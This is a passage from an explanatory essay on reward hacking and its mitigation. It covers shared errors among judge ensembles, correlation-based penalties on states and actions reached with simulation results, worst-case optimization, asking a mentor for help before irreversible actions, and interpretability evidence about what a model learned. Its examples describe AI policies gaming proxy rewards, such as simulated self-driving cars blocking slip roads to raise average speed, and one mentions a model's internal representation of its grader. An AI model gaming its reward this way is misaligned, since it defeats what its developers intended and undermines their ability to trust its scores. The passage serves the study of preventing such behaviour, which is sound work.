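With $\rho = 0.5$, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and a hundred judges only to 50.5%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also prove that one can't infer the size of the shared error from the scores. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five may have overrated it by 3.

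Developers therefore need an outside check, such as an exact test of the answer. If the check is unreliable, its errors look like an error shared by all the judges, because they shift every judge's comparison with the check by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks can separate these errors if the checks' mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' mistakes.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about training. They prove that training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on an ideal reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the members share errors. Members of ensembles that take little compute to train probably share many errors. The ensemble in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example,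 consists of ten reward heads on a single foundation model. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results with members that differed from pretraining onwards.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a useful warning that the training judgements didn't settle a case, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they did, or that anyone would endorse the score.

### Staying near familiar behaviour

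Developers can discourage the model from entering new situations instead of extending the reward to cover them. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) treat a written or learned reward as a proxy that makes sense for some range of behaviour, which they describe by a base policy. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explains that the base policy may be the behaviour the designer had in mind or the behaviour that supplied the data for a learned reward.

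A proxy $\tilde R$ counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy encounters. The two may differ by any amount on other states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a simulated motorway on which some cars drive themselves. The true reward is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When the self-driving cars optimize average speed, they block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone behind them waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in ordinary traffic isn't evidence about what happens in this case.

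The penalty compares how often the two policies encounter each state and action. Let $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_b$ be these frequencies for the new policy and the base policy, with later steps discounted. Their chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)} - 1$$

If the new policy goes nowhere that the base policy never goes, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

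where both gains are relative to the base policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Developers can't observe the left side, but they can train the model to increase the right side.

Suppose $r = 0.8$, and the base policy spends 1% of its time blocking slip roads. If the new policy raises this to 2% and otherwise behaves as before, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01 and the penalty is about 0.06 standard deviations. If it raises this to 50%, $\chi^2$ is about 24 and the penalty is about 3 standard deviations, so the proxy reward would have to rise by more than that to guarantee any true improvement. If the base policy never blocks slip roads, the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee.

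Developers of language models already use a penalty on differences in *actions*, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This can miss a gradual drift. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time kept its actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The following are median true rewards over five runs, with the best setting of each penalty:

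| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions reached | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented the disasters in all three simulations, but in the pandemic one it gave up most of the possible improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two types of penalty are equivalent, although the chi-squared version still did slightly better than the usual one.

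Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, develop this into worst-case planning. They consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in several environments, and their average results were higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations. But the correlation doesn't limit the true reward in states the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

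An agent trained this way would avoid blue doors if its base policy had never encountered one. The training changes the agent's behavior but doesn't determine what the training reward would be at a blue door. The definition of reward hacking doesn't require that value, but it does require the true reward in every situation the new policy reaches. The traffic example is easy to judge because people agree that blocked slip roads are bad. When people disagree about a new situation, the definition can't be applied because there is no agreed true reward to compare.

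### Feedback after deployment

Developers can keep rewarding the model after deployment. Each time someone judges a new situation, the objective gets a value for that situation, and further training can change what the model does next time. But by then the model has already acted once.

Suppose a delivery robot meets 1,000 new kinds of situation and has a 1% chance of mishandling each one the first time. If each mistake loses one parcel and feedback prevents a repeat, the developers can expect to lose ten parcels. If any mistake would be irreparable, the robot's chance of getting through all 1,000 situations without a mistake is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000.

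In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents avoid this case by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, or that someone periodically resets it to the start.

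Plaut and colleagues have the agent consult a mentor before it acts. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions. Later work by Plaut and colleagues also covers reward. Over time, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

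This can take an extremely long time. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total loss after $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n=10$, halving the bound on the average loss per step takes $2^{22}$, or about four million, times as many steps.

The guarantee also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and the blue door makes "similar" ambiguous. A blue door is close to the red doors from training in shape, but a red key is closer in colour, so an agent that measures similarity by colour might walk up to the key without asking. Trinh and Nguyen and their collaborators met this problem in CoinRun and maze games, where sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations were poor at detecting that the goal had moved. A simple rule that made the agent ask for help after spending a long time on a level without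 solving it worked better, but it doesn't help when the first wrong move does the damage.

Feedback also has to come from people who are free to object. The captive programmers on the farm keep giving feedback after deployment, but all of it is favourable because they are not free to object.

### Evidence from inside the model

The impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on behaviour, so developers might still choose between two models that give the same answers based on how each computes them.

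In a small demonstration, Lee and colleagues trained a model with two output heads on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. The two heads gave the same label to a training picture, but a heat map of the regions that influenced each head showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can choose the right head from this one picture, without a label from any new situation.

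It helped that the digit and the vehicle occupy different parts of the picture. A red door's colour and shape are in the same place, so a heat map would highlight the door whichever feature the agent used. Researchers would have to suppress the network's internal representation of "red" and see whether the agent still heads for doors. They did something similar with Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader.

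Suppose developers think an agent is equally likely to pursue doors or red things. A perfect record in red-door mazes leaves the odds even. They then apply an internal test that is positive for 80% of agents that pursue red things and 20% of agents that pursue doors. A positive result raises the probability that the agent pursues red things to 80%. But the developers must have tried the test on agents whose goals they knew to learn those two percentages, and they probably knew those goals from watching the agents in mazes with blue doors.

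Such evidence is about what the model learned. It can't show whether a blue door ought to count, because training would have produced the same network under either reading of the reward. It also becomes less reliable if developers reward the model for good test results. The test is then part of the training signal, and more than one kind of network may satisfy it, including the human simulator that drew random numbers from the predictor's internal state.
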